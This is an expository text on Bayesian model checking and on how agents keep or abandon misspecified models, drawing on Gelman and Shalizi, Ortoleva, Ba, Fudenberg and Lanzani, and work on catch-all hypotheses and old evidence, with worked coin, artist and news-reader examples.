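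Researchers can see that a model is wrong without having a rival model. Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists in 1900 knew of several results that Newtonian physics couldn't explain, such as the orbit of Mercury, before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Some statistical models of social networks failed similarly. When researchers fitted them, the simulated networks matched the real network's features exactly on average, but they fell into two groups, neither of which looked like the real network.

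### Using the data twice

A posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it, which can make the test too easy to pass. If the agent had chosen the number of heads as its test quantity, the fitted model would have predicted about 50 heads in 100 flips, matching the 50 observed. It would have passed just as easily with 80 heads, because it would then have predicted about 80. Some statisticians think the checks have too little power for this reason, and have proposed modified versions.

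The number of changes largely avoids this problem, since the agent's estimate depends only on the number of heads, not their order. In more complicated models, it may be hard to find a test quantity that the fitting hasn't affected. The analyst can instead fit the model to part of the data and test it on the rest. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) notes that the posterior then doesn't use all the data, and that the analyst usually has to fit the model several times with different splits.

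The data also influence which model the analyst tries next. In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* (2013), Gelman and Shalizi accept Stephen Senn's point that the error rates of the final model aren't those of the whole process of fitting, checking and refitting. They say they don't know how much this matters.

### Does a check need an alternative?

Someone who counts changes between heads and tails must already have some suspicion that flips depend on their neighbours. Klotz (1973) shows that if each flip may depend on the one before, the best unbiased test of independence is to count the runs, and the number of runs is the number of changes plus one. An agent could also have used Bayes' rule to find the problem if it had included this kind of dependence as a second model. With uniform priors on both chances, it would have favoured that model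 over independent flips by about 24 million to 1.

The same check would miss other patterns. A coin that repeats heads, heads, tails, tails gives 50 heads and 49 changes in 100 flips, about what the independent model predicts, even though each pair of consecutive flips determines the next one. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* notes that there are infinitely many possible test quantities, so the analyst has to guess which kinds of misfit to look for.

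Gelman and Shalizi adopt the philosopher Deborah Mayo's view that passing a test counts in a model's favour only if the test would probably have found an error had there been one. Counting the switches between heads and tails would almost always expose a coin that repeats its previous result 80% of the time. If the coin repeats its previous result only 55% of the time, a check on 100 flips would give a p-value below 5% less than a quarter of the time, so passing is little evidence against weak dependence.

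Kruschke thinks the p-value is unnecessary. He generated 50 data points from a gentle curve with occasional outliers, and fitted a straight line with normal noise. The curvature was visible on a graph. To test for it, he measured how far the two end points lay above the line and the two middle points below it. The p-value was 0.116, so by the usual standard the test did not reject the straight line. But when he added a squared term and allowed for outliers, the term's estimated coefficient was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, which excludes zero.

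Kruschke then tried to reject the expanded model, which had generated the data. He looked for odd patterns in the outliers, defined a test quantity to match one, and got a p-value of 0.032. An analyst who wants to reject a model can therefore keep trying test quantities until one gives a low p-value. Kruschke recommends using the graph to notice a possible problem, then building a model that includes it and estimating the new parameter by Bayes' rule.

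That seems good advice when one can build the larger model, because an estimate of curvature is more informative than a p-value. His first example is weaker evidence against p-values in general, since his test used only four of the 50 points and the outliers had inflated the straight-line model's estimate of the noise. The advice also doesn't remove the need for a check, since he added the squared term because he had seen the curve.

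### Can a check be Bayesian?

Kruschke suggests that even looking at a graph may be a form of Bayesian inference. According to some theories in cognitive science, the mind assigns prior probabilities to a large stock of possible patterns and perceives whichever ones the evidence makes probable. If so, an analyst who notices a curve in the graph is updating, but over a much larger set of hypotheses than the statistical model contains.

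Gelman and Shalizi accept that he may be right. They imagine an artificial intelligence programmed to do Bayesian data analysis. It could estimate parameters and perhaps expand its models from a stock of components, but they don't see how it would judge whether simulated data look like real data without a "homunculus" inside it to make the comparison. They would be interested in automating that step.

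If Kruschke is right, checking is part of a larger Bayesian inference, but it happens outside the inference that needs checking. The coin agent's posterior covers only the chance of heads, so nothing in it can prompt the agent to count changes. The larger inference has limits too. Kruschke accepts that the alternatives an analyst can consider depend on a "mental prior".

Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, agree that researchers should check and revise their models, but want to keep inference centred on the probabilities of hypotheses. They disagree with Gelman and Shalizi partly about priors. Gelman and Shalizi use a prior to stabilise estimates and don't require it to express anyone's beliefs. Morey and colleagues object that if the prior isn't a real probability distribution, it is unclear what the posterior means, or what one learns when data simulated from it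 don't match the real data. Gelman and Shalizi partly concede this, since a model that assumes less can be refuted in fewer ways. They still won't rely on the probabilities of models, because these depend too much on arbitrary choices such as the width of a prior.

They also admit, as Mayo pointed out, that they have no general rule for when a discrepancy is large enough to matter or for what to do about it. With enough data, every model fails some check, so the decision to revise has to depend on what the model is for.

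### Ortoleva's rule

Economists have proposed a precise rule for when to abandon a prior. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva 2010, published in 2012) describes an investor who relies on one economic model. In normal times she updates it by Bayes' rule. Then a financial crisis happens that was very unlikely under her model, and she wonders whether she was using the wrong one.

The agent has a list of possible priors, a probability for each of them, and a threshold *ε*. The rule works as follows:

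1. At first, the agent uses only the most probable prior on the list.
2. If new information had a probability above *ε* under that prior, the agent updates the prior by Bayes' rule.
3. Otherwise, it returns to the list and multiplies the probability of each prior by the probability which that prior gave to the information.
4. It adopts the prior with the highest result and updates it on the information.

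Suppose an agent assigns 90% probability to a coin being fair and 10% to it landing heads three quarters of the time, and uses a threshold of 1%. It then learns the results of several flips all at once. The table compares the agent's forecast of the chance of heads on the next flip with that of an ordinary Bayesian who averages over both possibilities.

| Report | Probability if the coin is fair | Ordinary Bayesian's forecast | Forecast under Ortoleva's rule |
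|---|---|---|---|
| Six heads in a row | 1.6% | 64% | 50% |
| Seven heads in a row | 0.8% | 66% | 75% |

Ortoleva's agent ignores the second coin until the evidence crosses the threshold, then switches to it completely. He designed the rule partly to explain experiments in which people overreact to unexpected news. He thinks using one model at a time is realistic because considering every model takes a lot of effort.

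Ortoleva derives his rule by replacing one assumption of the standard theory, dynamic consistency. Under dynamic consistency, learning that an event has occurred doesn't change the agent's preference between two plans that differ only if that event occurs. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility, this implies Bayes' rule. Ortoleva instead assumes a condition that rules out circular beliefs. Suppose that on learning *A* the agent would be sure of *B*, on learning *B* it would be sure of *C*, and on learning *C* it would be sure of *A*. Its preferences must then be the same after all three. He proves that, for a finite number of possible states of the world, the agents that satisfy this condition and the usual axioms are exactly those that follow his rule. With a threshold of zero, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian until something happens that it had considered impossible. Bayes'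 rule would then divide zero by zero, but Ortoleva's rule still determines which prior the agent adopts next.

An agent that breaks Bayes' rule is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Before the flips, the agent in the table would accept 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the eighth flip is heads. The sale is cancelled and refunded unless the first seven flips are all heads. After seven heads, the agent would buy the ticket back for 75 cents, losing 25 cents. Beforehand, it would also pay about 0.2 cents to insure against this loss, since it thinks seven heads has a 1 in 128 chance. If it makes all these trades, it loses the 0.2 cents whatever happens. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that, in general, the guaranteed losses are small if the agent rarely changes its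 model.

Ortoleva's rule measures surprise by the probability of the information as a whole, while a posterior predictive check uses one feature of the data. Every exact sequence of seven flips has a probability of 1 in 128 under a fair coin, so a report of four heads and three tails in a particular order would also send the agent back to its list of priors, though it would choose the fair coin again. A check can reject a model even when the agent has nothing to replace it with, but Ortoleva's agent only chooses among priors it already has. If none of them allows for dependence between flips, it will adopt another model of independent flips, however rarely the flips switch between heads and tails.

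### Misfit outside the data

Comparing a model's predictions with the data would expose several of the errors described in earlier sections. The dieter's records contradict her causal graph, and the monopolist's sales at the higher price are so far below her forecast that a few observations would be enough to reject her model.

A check can find misfit only in data the agent has collected. Before the barometer agent touches the needle, its graph reproduces every frequency of readings and storms, so no check on those frequencies could reveal that the arrow is wrong. Gelman and Shalizi warn that even a model that passes every possible check is open to criticism, particularly when it contains variables nobody can observe.

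The buyer who ignores selection is in a self-confirming equilibrium, so his model also passes. If he offered 0.2 half the time and 0.3 the other half, he could test his model by comparing the goods he bought at each offer. They would be worth 0.40 on average at the lower offer and 0.45 at the higher one, and after fifty purchases at each, that gap would typically be more than three standard errors. He would then know that his model was wrong, but he has no reason under that model to make the higher offers.

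## Why a wrong model can outlast the true one

An agent can keep a false model forever even if it knows of the true one, is willing to switch to it and collects unlimited data. So showing the true model to the buyer who ignores selection may not be enough to make him adopt it.

The economist Cuimin Ba worked out when a wrong model can outlast the true one. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) describes an agent that can change its model as well as its parameters. The *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2026 as *Robust Misspecified Models*.

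### A rule for switching

Ba's agent uses one model at a time and knows of one rival. Each model has its own parameters and its own prior over them. In every period the agent does the following:

1. It calculates the Bayes factor for the rival against its current model, using all the data so far.
2. If the Bayes factor is above a fixed threshold, which is greater than 1, the agent adopts the rival. Otherwise it keeps its model.
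3. It updates the parameters of both models by Bayes' rule.
4. It takes the action that is best according to the model it is now using.

The agent can also switch back if the model it abandoned later outperforms its replacement by the same factor. Ba mentions a threshold of 20, which Kass and Raftery count as strong evidence.

Unlike Ortoleva's agent, this agent doesn't react to an improbable event if the event was also improbable under the rival model. It also doesn't assign probabilities to the models and average their predictions. Ba thinks people can't plausibly do this for worldviews that contradict each other, such as earth-centred and sun-centred astronomy.

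### The overconfident artist

In Ba's main example, an artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each period. His sales are

$$(\text{effort}+\text{talent})\times\text{demand}+\text{noise}$$

and an effort of *a* costs him *a*(*a* + 0.5). His talent is 1 and the demand for art is 2. The best effort is 1, which brings in sales of 4 and leaves 2.5 after costs. Making no effort leaves 2, and an effort of 2 leaves only 1.

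The artist knows the formula but is certain of a wrong value for his talent, so he uses his sales to estimate demand. Suppose he thinks his talent is 2, so that at an effort of 1 he expects sales of three times demand. He sells 4 and concludes that demand is about 1.33. Effort is worthwhile only if demand is at least 1.5, so he stops making any. His sales fall to 2, and he concludes that demand is only 1, which makes effort look even less worthwhile.

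He now predicts his sales perfectly, because (0 + 2) × 1 and (0 + 1) × 2 are both 2. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which his beliefs are wrong only about efforts he doesn't make. He thinks an effort of 1 would leave him 1.5, but it would leave him 2.5. His model and the true one give the same forecast in every period, so if he compares them, new sales never change the Bayes factor between them.

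An underconfident artist who thinks his talent is 0 can't settle on one level of effort in this way. At an effort of 1 he sells 4 and infers a demand of 4, which makes an effort of 2 look best. At an effort of 2 he sells 6 and infers a demand of 3, so he goes back to 1. No single value of demand explains his sales at both efforts.

To see how fast evidence against his model accumulates, suppose the noise has variance 1 and he considers only demands of 3 and 4, which he initially thinks equally likely. Each period at an effort of 1 adds 0.5 on average to the log odds for a demand of 4, and each period at an effort of 2 subtracts 2. In the long run he therefore spends about four periods in five at the lower effort. The log score of either demand value then falls behind that of the true model by about 0.4 per period. The Bayes factor for the true model passes 20 after about ten periods and a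 million after about 35.

Once he adopts the true model, he always makes an effort of 1, and his old model could also explain those sales with a demand of 4. But the Bayes factor covers his whole record, so he would switch back only if the old model went from 20 times worse than the true one to 20 times better.

### Is overconfidence more durable?

The artist's problem is asymmetric, but underconfidence doesn't always fail. The table shows where he can settle under different beliefs about his talent, provided he considers the demand values he would need.

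| Believed talent | Effort | Inferred demand | Sales he predicts | Income after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6, correctly | 1 |
| 0 | Alternates between 1 and 2 | Never settles | Wrong at one effort or both | Between 1 and 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.67 | 4, correctly | 2.5 |
| 1 (true) | 1 | 2 | 4, correctly | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 or 1 | 1.33 or 1.6 | 2 or 4, correctly | 2 or 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2, correctly | 2 |

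Mild underconfidence survives and does no harm. Extreme underconfidence also survives, and it harms the agent more than overconfidence does. Only beliefs between about −0.29 and 0.14 have no self-confirming equilibrium.

Ba proves a general result of this kind for problems in which effort yields more when outside conditions are better. Any degree of overconfidence can survive, while underconfidence survives only in separate ranges. Ba's *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (2025) adds that the ranges in which underconfidence doesn't survive never vanish, however finely effort is divided.

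The difference comes from the direction of the feedback. An overconfident artist who lowers his effort also lowers his estimate of demand, which justifies the lower effort. When an underconfident artist raises his effort, his estimate of demand falls, which undermines the decision to work harder.

Ba offers this as a reason why overconfidence is more common, alongside the usual explanation that people enjoy thinking well of themselves. But a different learning problem can give the opposite result. In *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, Lemoine (2018) argues that if people try harder when they are confident and believe that effort reliably improves outcomes, they unlearn overconfidence faster than underconfidence and end up underconfident on average. If they believe that effort exposes them more to chance, they end up overconfident. Unlike Ba, Lemoine reads the evidence as showing that both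 errors are widespread.

Pessimism can persist in the same way. In an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), Ba compares investors who are wrong about the stock market. Extreme pessimists keep their money in safe assets, so they see nothing that contradicts their beliefs, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn what the market is like.

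### Would averaging over the models help?

The wrong model can persist even if the artist is an ordinary Bayesian who weighs both models at once instead of switching between them. Suppose he gives 60% probability to a talent of 2 with a demand of 1, and 40% to the truth. He expects to keep 2 if he makes no effort and 1.9 if he makes an effort of 1, so he makes no effort if he cares only about the present. Both hypotheses then predict sales of 2, so his probabilities never change.

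The agent gives the true hypothesis a high probability, but he is stuck, like the central bank that never tries a fixed exchange rate. If he were patient, he would probably give up 0.1 per period for a few periods to find out which hypothesis is right.

Patience doesn't help Ba's artist as much. In an extension, Ba considers agents that care about the future but plan as if they will always keep their current model. Once such an artist is certain of demand as well as his talent, he sees no more value in experiments than the buyer did. Ba's main results still hold for these agents. Ba leaves open what an agent would do if it expected to change its model.

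### The two conditions for persistence

In Ba's terms, a model persists against a rival if there is a positive probability that the agent eventually settles on the model permanently. Ba calls a model globally robust if it can persist against every possible rival, including the true model. Two conditions determine whether a model is globally robust.

To outlast the true model, a wrong model must have a stable self-confirming equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable if an agent who never considered any other model has a positive probability of ending up taking only the equilibrium actions. This is guaranteed if every other action looks strictly worse under the equilibrium belief. If the agent is indifferent between its usual action and another, chance fluctuations in its beliefs may keep causing it to switch.

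The prior must also give a probability of at least 1 divided by the threshold to the parameter values that support such equilibria. With a threshold of 20, that minimum is 5%.

The reason for this figure is easiest to see when the agent has only one action. Suppose it works at a task that succeeds half the time. Its model says that the chance of success is 50% if it is lucky and 30% if it is not, and the prior probability of being lucky is *π*. The rival simply says 50%. Let *L* be the probability of the results under a 50% chance, and *L*′ their probability under a 30% chance. The Bayes factor for the rival is

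$$\frac{L}{\pi L+(1-\pi)L'}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\pi}$$

If *π* is 10%, the Bayes factor can never exceed 10, so an agent with a switching threshold of 20 never switches. If *π* is 4%, the Bayes factor approaches 25 as evidence against bad luck accumulates, so the agent switches, even though its own model was correctly specified and it had by then used that model to learn the right answer.

A false rival might fit the data better than the true process by luck, but the probability that any given rival ever fits 20 times better is at most 1 in 20. An artist who is certain that his talent is 2 and demand is 1 predicts his sales as well as the true process does. If he switches only when a rival fits 20 times better than his own model, he has at least a 95% chance of never switching to any given rival.

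The same models can be globally robust under *some* prior at any threshold above 1. If a model has no stable self-confirming equilibrium, the evidence against it keeps growing, so a higher threshold only delays its rejection. A higher threshold does allow the other models to survive with less concentrated priors.

The condition on the prior is exact only if the model has no "traps", actions that prevent the agent from returning to the equilibrium. Suppose an agent chooses between a risky task and a safe one, each of which actually succeeds half the time. The rival model is correct. The agent's own model gives the risky task a 50% chance of success if the agent has good luck and 30% if it has bad luck, and gives the safe task a 40% chance either way. The agent starts out thinking good and bad luck equally likely, chooses the risky task unless it thinks bad luck is more likely, and has a threshold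 of 1.1.

If the first attempt at the risky task succeeds, the Bayes factor in favor of the true model is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and the agent abandons its own model. If the attempt fails, the agent keeps its model but concludes that it is probably unlucky and moves to the safe task. There it learns nothing more about its luck and succeeds more often than its model predicts, so it eventually abandons the model anyway. Always choosing the risky task would have been a self-confirming equilibrium, but the successes that would make the agent confident in its luck also make it abandon its model.

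Ba's theorems don't imply that most agents with a robust false model will keep it, since persistence requires only a positive probability that they do. A definition that required certainty would exclude every model, including the true one, because for any model one can construct a nearly identical rival that has a chance of permanently replacing it after a lucky run of data.

### Small changes and shared assumptions

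People who won't consider a new worldview may still accept small corrections. Ba shows that if a model can't survive radical rivals under any prior, there is also a nearby rival it can't survive. Moving each of the model's predictions slightly towards the truth produces such a rival. Because KL divergence is convex, this rival fits better wherever the original was wrong. An underconfident artist who rejected the true model as too radical would still abandon his old model for this nearby one.

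This assumes that the corrections can go in any direction. If every rival shares the model's mistaken assumption, there may be no better model nearby. For example, the buyer who sees the value of every good expects to earn more than he does. If he considers only models in which a good's value doesn't depend on whether its seller accepts, changing his estimate of the average value won't remove the error. Ba proves that, within a restricted family, a model can persist at a stable Berk–Nash equilibrium if no nearby member of the family predicts better in a suitable sense, so its forecasts can stay wrong forever.

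### Why a simple false model can beat a complex true one

The penalty for flexible models can favour a false model over the true one. If a correct model has a hundred equally likely parameter values, the true value gets a prior probability of only 1%. A false model may have just one or two values, all of which fit the data the agent collects when it acts on them.

Ba illustrates this with a reader who chooses between three news outlets. The world can favour the left, favour the right or be balanced, and each outlet reports some stories that suit the left and some that suit the right. The world is in fact balanced. The correct model allows for all three states and for the outlets' biases. The false model leaves out the balanced state and underestimates the biases.

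| Outlet | Actual share of left-friendly stories | Correct model: left, balanced, right | False model: left, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 60% | 70%, 60%, 50% | 60%, 50% |
| Neutral | 50% | 60%, 50%, 40% | 50%, 50% |
| Right-wing | 40% | 50%, 40%, 30% | 50%, 40% |

Ba assumes that readers prefer the outlet that matches their view of the world. A reader with the false model who believes that the world favours the left reads the left-wing outlet and finds 60% left-friendly stories, exactly as she expected. One who believes the opposite reads the right-wing outlet, and its stories also match her expectations. Both of the false model's parameter values support a self-confirming equilibrium, so the model is globally robust under every prior. The correct model is globally robust only if its prior assigns the balanced state a probability of at least 1 divided by the threshold.

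A reader can even move from the correct model to the false one. Suppose she uses the correct model but starts out 98% sure that the world favours the left, with 1% on each of the other states. She reads the left-wing outlet, expects 70% left-friendly stories and finds 60%. This fits the balanced state in her model, but that state had a prior of only 1%. It fits the left-leaning state in the false model equally well, and that state had a prior of 50%. If she keeps reading the same outlet and the share stays at 60%, the Bayes factor for the false model passes 20 after about 185 stories and approaches 50. After she switches, the outlet's stories keep confirming her new model.

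In the published version, Ba proves that the chance of such a replacement approaches 100% as the reader's initial opinion approaches certainty that the world favours one side. If she instead gave each state a prior of one third, then with a switching threshold of 20 she would switch only if the false model happened to fit the data nearly seven times better than the truth, which has at most a 15% chance. So the correct model fails here mainly because she started with a very bad prior.

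### Other ways to compare models

The true model would be even less secure without the penalty for flexibility. Suppose the agent compares how well each model fits at its best parameter value, instead of averaging over the prior. A rival that contains all the current model's hypotheses and many more then never fits worse, and it can fit better by matching the noise. Ba shows that if outcomes vary continuously, no model is globally robust under this rule, whatever the threshold.

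Considering many rival models at once creates a similar problem. Suppose an action has 30 equally likely outcomes, one of them very bad, and the agent starts with the true model. The agent compares it with 30 rivals, each of which puts nearly all its probability on a different outcome. Whichever outcome occurs first, one rival will have given it a probability about 29 times higher than the true model did, so an agent that switches when this ratio passes 20 will switch to that rival.

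In Ba's version of this example, all the rival models overestimate the risk of the costly outcome, so once the agent switches to one, it starts paying a small fee for an alternative action. All the models make the same predictions about that action, so taking it produces no evidence against the new model, and the agent keeps paying the unnecessary fee forever. Ba's main result still holds if the threshold is higher than the number of rivals.

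### Selection by payoff

A model can also spread because the people who use it do well. In *Which misspecifications persist?* (2020), Fudenberg and Lanzani consider a population that lives in generations. Each generation fits its models to the actions and outcomes of the one before, then chooses the actions that look best. Models that lead to higher payoffs become more common. Occasionally a few "mutants" adopt a version of the prevailing model that allows additional parameter values. An equilibrium resists the mutation if the original behaviour continues.

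The monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 shows how a mutation can succeed. Suppose a population of sellers uses her model, and 1 in 36 of them charges 10 while the rest charge 2. A few mutants use a model that lets the intercept of the demand curve go slightly above her limit of 40. Each unit they add to the intercept raises their best estimate of the slope by a third of a unit, so 2 looks strictly better to them than 10. They always charge 2 and earn 68 on average, while the others average 66.7, so the new model spreads.

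But a model that fits better can also lead to a worse action. Suppose the firm that can charge 4 or 6 faces the steep demand, 15 − 2*p*, but considers only the hypothesis 8 − *p*. It charges 4, sells 7 units instead of the 4 it expects, and earns 28. A mutant who also considers 11 − *p* finds that this hypothesis fits sales at a price of 4 perfectly. It implies that a price of 6 would earn 30, so the mutant charges 6, sells only 3 units and earns 18. Selection by payoff eliminates the mutants, and the firm's bad forecasts persist.

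Ba's agent would earn less than the original firm in this example. With noise of variance 1, it would soon abandon 8 − *p* for 11 − *p* and raise its price to 6. Sales at that price would fit 8 − *p* better, so it would eventually switch back. In the long run it would charge 6 about three quarters of the time and earn 20.5 on average, compared with 28 for a firm that never questioned its model.

Both theories predict that the original error can survive when it affects only actions that nobody takes. Fudenberg and Lanzani show that a self-confirming equilibrium resists every mutation, because an expanded model can't explain the data any better and the mutants can go on acting as before. Ba points out that this result depends on mutants keeping the old hypotheses when they add new ones. An artist born with *only* the true beliefs would make an effort of 1 and earn 2.5, compared with 2 for his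 overconfident neighbours.

Mutants can also change behaviour without earning more themselves. If they try something different, their results become evidence for everyone, and people with the old model may discover a better action. Variety in a population helps for a similar reason. People who share a model but have different preferences take different actions, and their combined data make a new model less likely to lead to a harmful change. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that closed groups of similar people are therefore more likely to keep false beliefs.

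### Evidence that nobody looks at

In both theories, people use all the data they have. Tristan Gagnon-Bartsch, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein instead suggest that people notice only what their current model treats as relevant to their decisions. As Fudenberg and Lanzani summarise the theory, people may switch to a model that includes the truth after they find that their own is wrong about an event they were watching. An error about anything else can last, even if the evidence against it is easy to see.

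This would explain why Spiegler's dieter never checks her records. In her model, the supplement affects her health only through the chemical, so she has no reason to make the comparison that would show the model is wrong.

A field study of seaweed farmers in Indonesia supports this explanation. In *Learning Through Noticing* (2014), Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Schwartzstein surveyed farmers who grow seaweed by tying small pieces, called pods, to lines in the sea. About 86% couldn't say what size of pod they used. Trials of different pod sizes on the farmers' own plots showed that size affected income and that many farmers were using sizes far from the best one. Taking part in the trials and seeing the harvests didn't change what the farmers did. They changed their methods only after the researchers gave them a summary that pointed out how pod size affected income.

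Ba's mechanism doesn't fit this case well, because the farmers had the evidence that would have corrected them. They seem to have had no reason to look at pod size.

*Mental Models and Learning* (Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel, 2024) reports a similar failure in a laboratory experiment. Participants judged how likely a project was to succeed, knowing that 15% of projects succeed and that a test gives the right result 80% of the time. After a positive test, the correct chance of success is 41%, but many people neglect the low base rate and give answers near 80%. Participants did this for 200 rounds and learned after each one whether the project had succeeded. Their answers improved but stayed too high on average. Another group, which received the same feedback but not the two percentages, ended up closer to the correct answer.

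In 200 rounds, a participant would see about 58 positive tests. Those results alone would typically favour 41% over 80% by about a billion to one, so an agent that followed Ba's rule would have abandoned 80% long before the end. The participants' guesses also had no effect on which projects succeeded, so this wasn't a self-confirming equilibrium. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel conclude that a wrong mental model makes people confident in their first answer, and that they then pay less attention to feedback. This resembles selective attention, except that people neglected evidence about the quantity they were estimating. According to Fudenberg and Lanzani, a 2020 paper by the same three economists found that people who face evidence they can't explain tend to adjust their models slightly and usually don't arrive at the correct one.

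## Hypotheses the agent has not considered

The agent in Cuimin Ba's theory switches models when a rival fits the data much better, so it can abandon a wrong model only if someone has given it a rival. Often nobody has thought of the right one yet. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory of gravity. Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts slightly with each orbit, mostly because other planets pull on the planet, but it was shifting faster than the theory predicted. Later measurements put the excess at 43 arcseconds per century, about a hundredth of a degree.

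Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet or a group of small bodies was pulling on Mercury from inside its orbit. He had good reason, because in 1846 he had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus the same way, and observers found Neptune within a degree of where he said it would be. Astronomers looked for the new planet, Vulcan, for decades, and a few thought they had seen it. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested instead that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016, not 2. In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated the orbit from his new theory, general relativity, and got 43 arcseconds without any unseen matter.

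A Bayesian agent in 1859 could have spread its probability over every possible mass and position of Vulcan, and each failed search would have shifted probability to the possibilities not yet ruled out. It could also have treated the exponent in Newton's law of gravity as a parameter. But it could not have reached general relativity, in which gravity is a curvature of space and time, because nobody's prior contained that hypothesis.

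### A probability for "none of the above"

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that a Bayesian agent should always keep a catch-all hypothesis, which is that every hypothesis on its list is false. If the agent gives the catch-all a positive probability, it is no longer certain that its list contains the truth.

The difficulty is that the catch-all hypothesis makes no predictions. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who tests five of a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five dishes test positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one.

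Suppose she had put 1% on the catch-all and split the rest equally between the two kitchens. To update, she needs the probability of five positive tests if neither hypothesis is true, and that depends on what is true instead.

| If the catch-all implied that | Probability of five positives | Catch-all's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every test is positive | 1 | 98% |
| Half of all tests are positive | 1/32 | 66% |
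| One test in ten is positive | 1/100,000 | 0.06% |

If she chose one of these rows, the catch-all would become an ordinary hypothesis, and she would need another catch-all for the possibilities it left out.

Shimony thought the catch-all shouldn't have a numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop this idea in two versions. In the "vocal" version, the agent writes the catch-all's prior and likelihood as symbols without values. Every posterior contains unknown terms, but these cancel in ratios, so the inspector can still work out that a careless kitchen is now 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one. In the "silent" version, she leaves the catch-all out of her calculations and treats every probability as conditional on her current list. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prefer the silent version, partly because it is unclear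 what a probability without a value means. The silent version is also closer to what statisticians do when they tentatively assume a model.

Neither version includes a rule for when to look for a new hypothesis. The inspector might look for one because the results were very improbable under both of her hypotheses, but Wenmackers and Romeijn leave that decision outside their theory. She also can't use the catch-all to predict the result from a sixth dish.

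### Adding hypotheses as people invent them

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book gave Bayesian decision theory its best-known axioms, didn't expect anyone to list every possibility in advance. A person who took the theory literally would choose a single plan for their whole life, covering everything that could happen. Savage called this ridiculous and thought even planning a picnic this way was beyond human ability. He therefore applied his theory to "small worlds", simplified descriptions of a decision that ignore most distinctions between possible states. He admitted he had no general rule for choosing a good small world and thought the choice might always be a matter of judgement.

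An agent that starts with a small world needs a way to enlarge it. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed one in 2013 under the name "reverse Bayesianism". They describe an agent that discovers new actions or new outcomes, and they derive from axioms about its choices that its old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. If a new hypothesis receives probability *p*, each old hypothesis $h_i$ changes to

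$$P_{\text{new}}(h_i)=(1-p)\,P_{\text{old}}(h_i)$$

The rule has this name because, if the agent later rules out the new hypothesis, Bayes' rule returns it to its old beliefs. Wenmackers and Romeijn use the same rule for statistical hypotheses. In their account, the agent takes *p* from the catch-all, a step that the philosopher John Earman had described as "shaving off" a piece of it.

Neither proposal determines *p*. An agent can also preserve the ratios between its old hypotheses and still change its conclusions sharply. After five positive tests, the inspector wonders whether her test strips are contaminated and would turn positive whatever was in the dish. If she gives this hypothesis a prior of 1% and applies it to the results she already has, its posterior probability is 98%. Her two original hypotheses keep their ratio of 3.2 million to one. But results from contaminated strips are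 not evidence about the kitchen, so she should now think the kitchen is about as likely to be careful as careless.

This is consistent with the rule, because her original hypotheses also included the assumption that the strips worked. The rule preserves the odds between "careless with good strips" and "careful with good strips", while the odds between "careless" and "careful" change from millions to one to almost even. An agent can therefore apply the rule correctly only if it knows which assumptions its old hypotheses contained, but it may not notice an assumption until someone questions it.

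### Evidence the agent already has

Einstein regarded Mercury's orbit as strong support for general relativity, although astronomers had known about it for over fifty years. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that this is hard to explain in Bayesian terms. If an agent is already certain of some evidence *e*, then *P*(*e*) = 1, and

$$P(h \mid e)=\frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}=P(h)$$

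so the evidence can't raise the probability of any hypothesis.

Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that the theory's probability rose because Einstein learned in 1915 that it implied Mercury's known orbit, not because of the orbit itself. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic to this kind of answer, but point out that it assumes the theory is already among the agent's hypotheses. They address the earlier step of adding a hypothesis. The agent can give the new hypothesis the prior it would have had before the evidence arrived, and then update on everything it has seen.

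It can matter a great deal whether the agent assigns a new hypothesis a current probability or a prior that it then updates on past data. For example, the coin agent with the hypotheses 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 is 99.9% sure of 0.6 after 100 flips with 50 heads. Someone now suggests 0.5. If the agent gives 0.5 a current probability of 1%, it will typically need more than 200 further flips to reach even odds. If it gives 0.5 a prior of 1% and applies the first 100 flips, the probability of 0.5 immediately rises to 24%.

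But crediting new hypotheses with old evidence makes it easy to cheat by fitting a hypothesis to that evidence. Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.9, the agent already has that hypothesis, and it has seen 100 flips with 90 heads. Someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly those 100 results and will land tails next. This hypothesis gives the observed flips a probability of 1, while the true one gives them a probability of about 8 in a quadrillion. Even with a prior of one in a quadrillion, the new hypothesis would rise to a probability of about 12%. The next flip will probably refute it, but then someone can propose another hypothesis fitted to all the flips so far.

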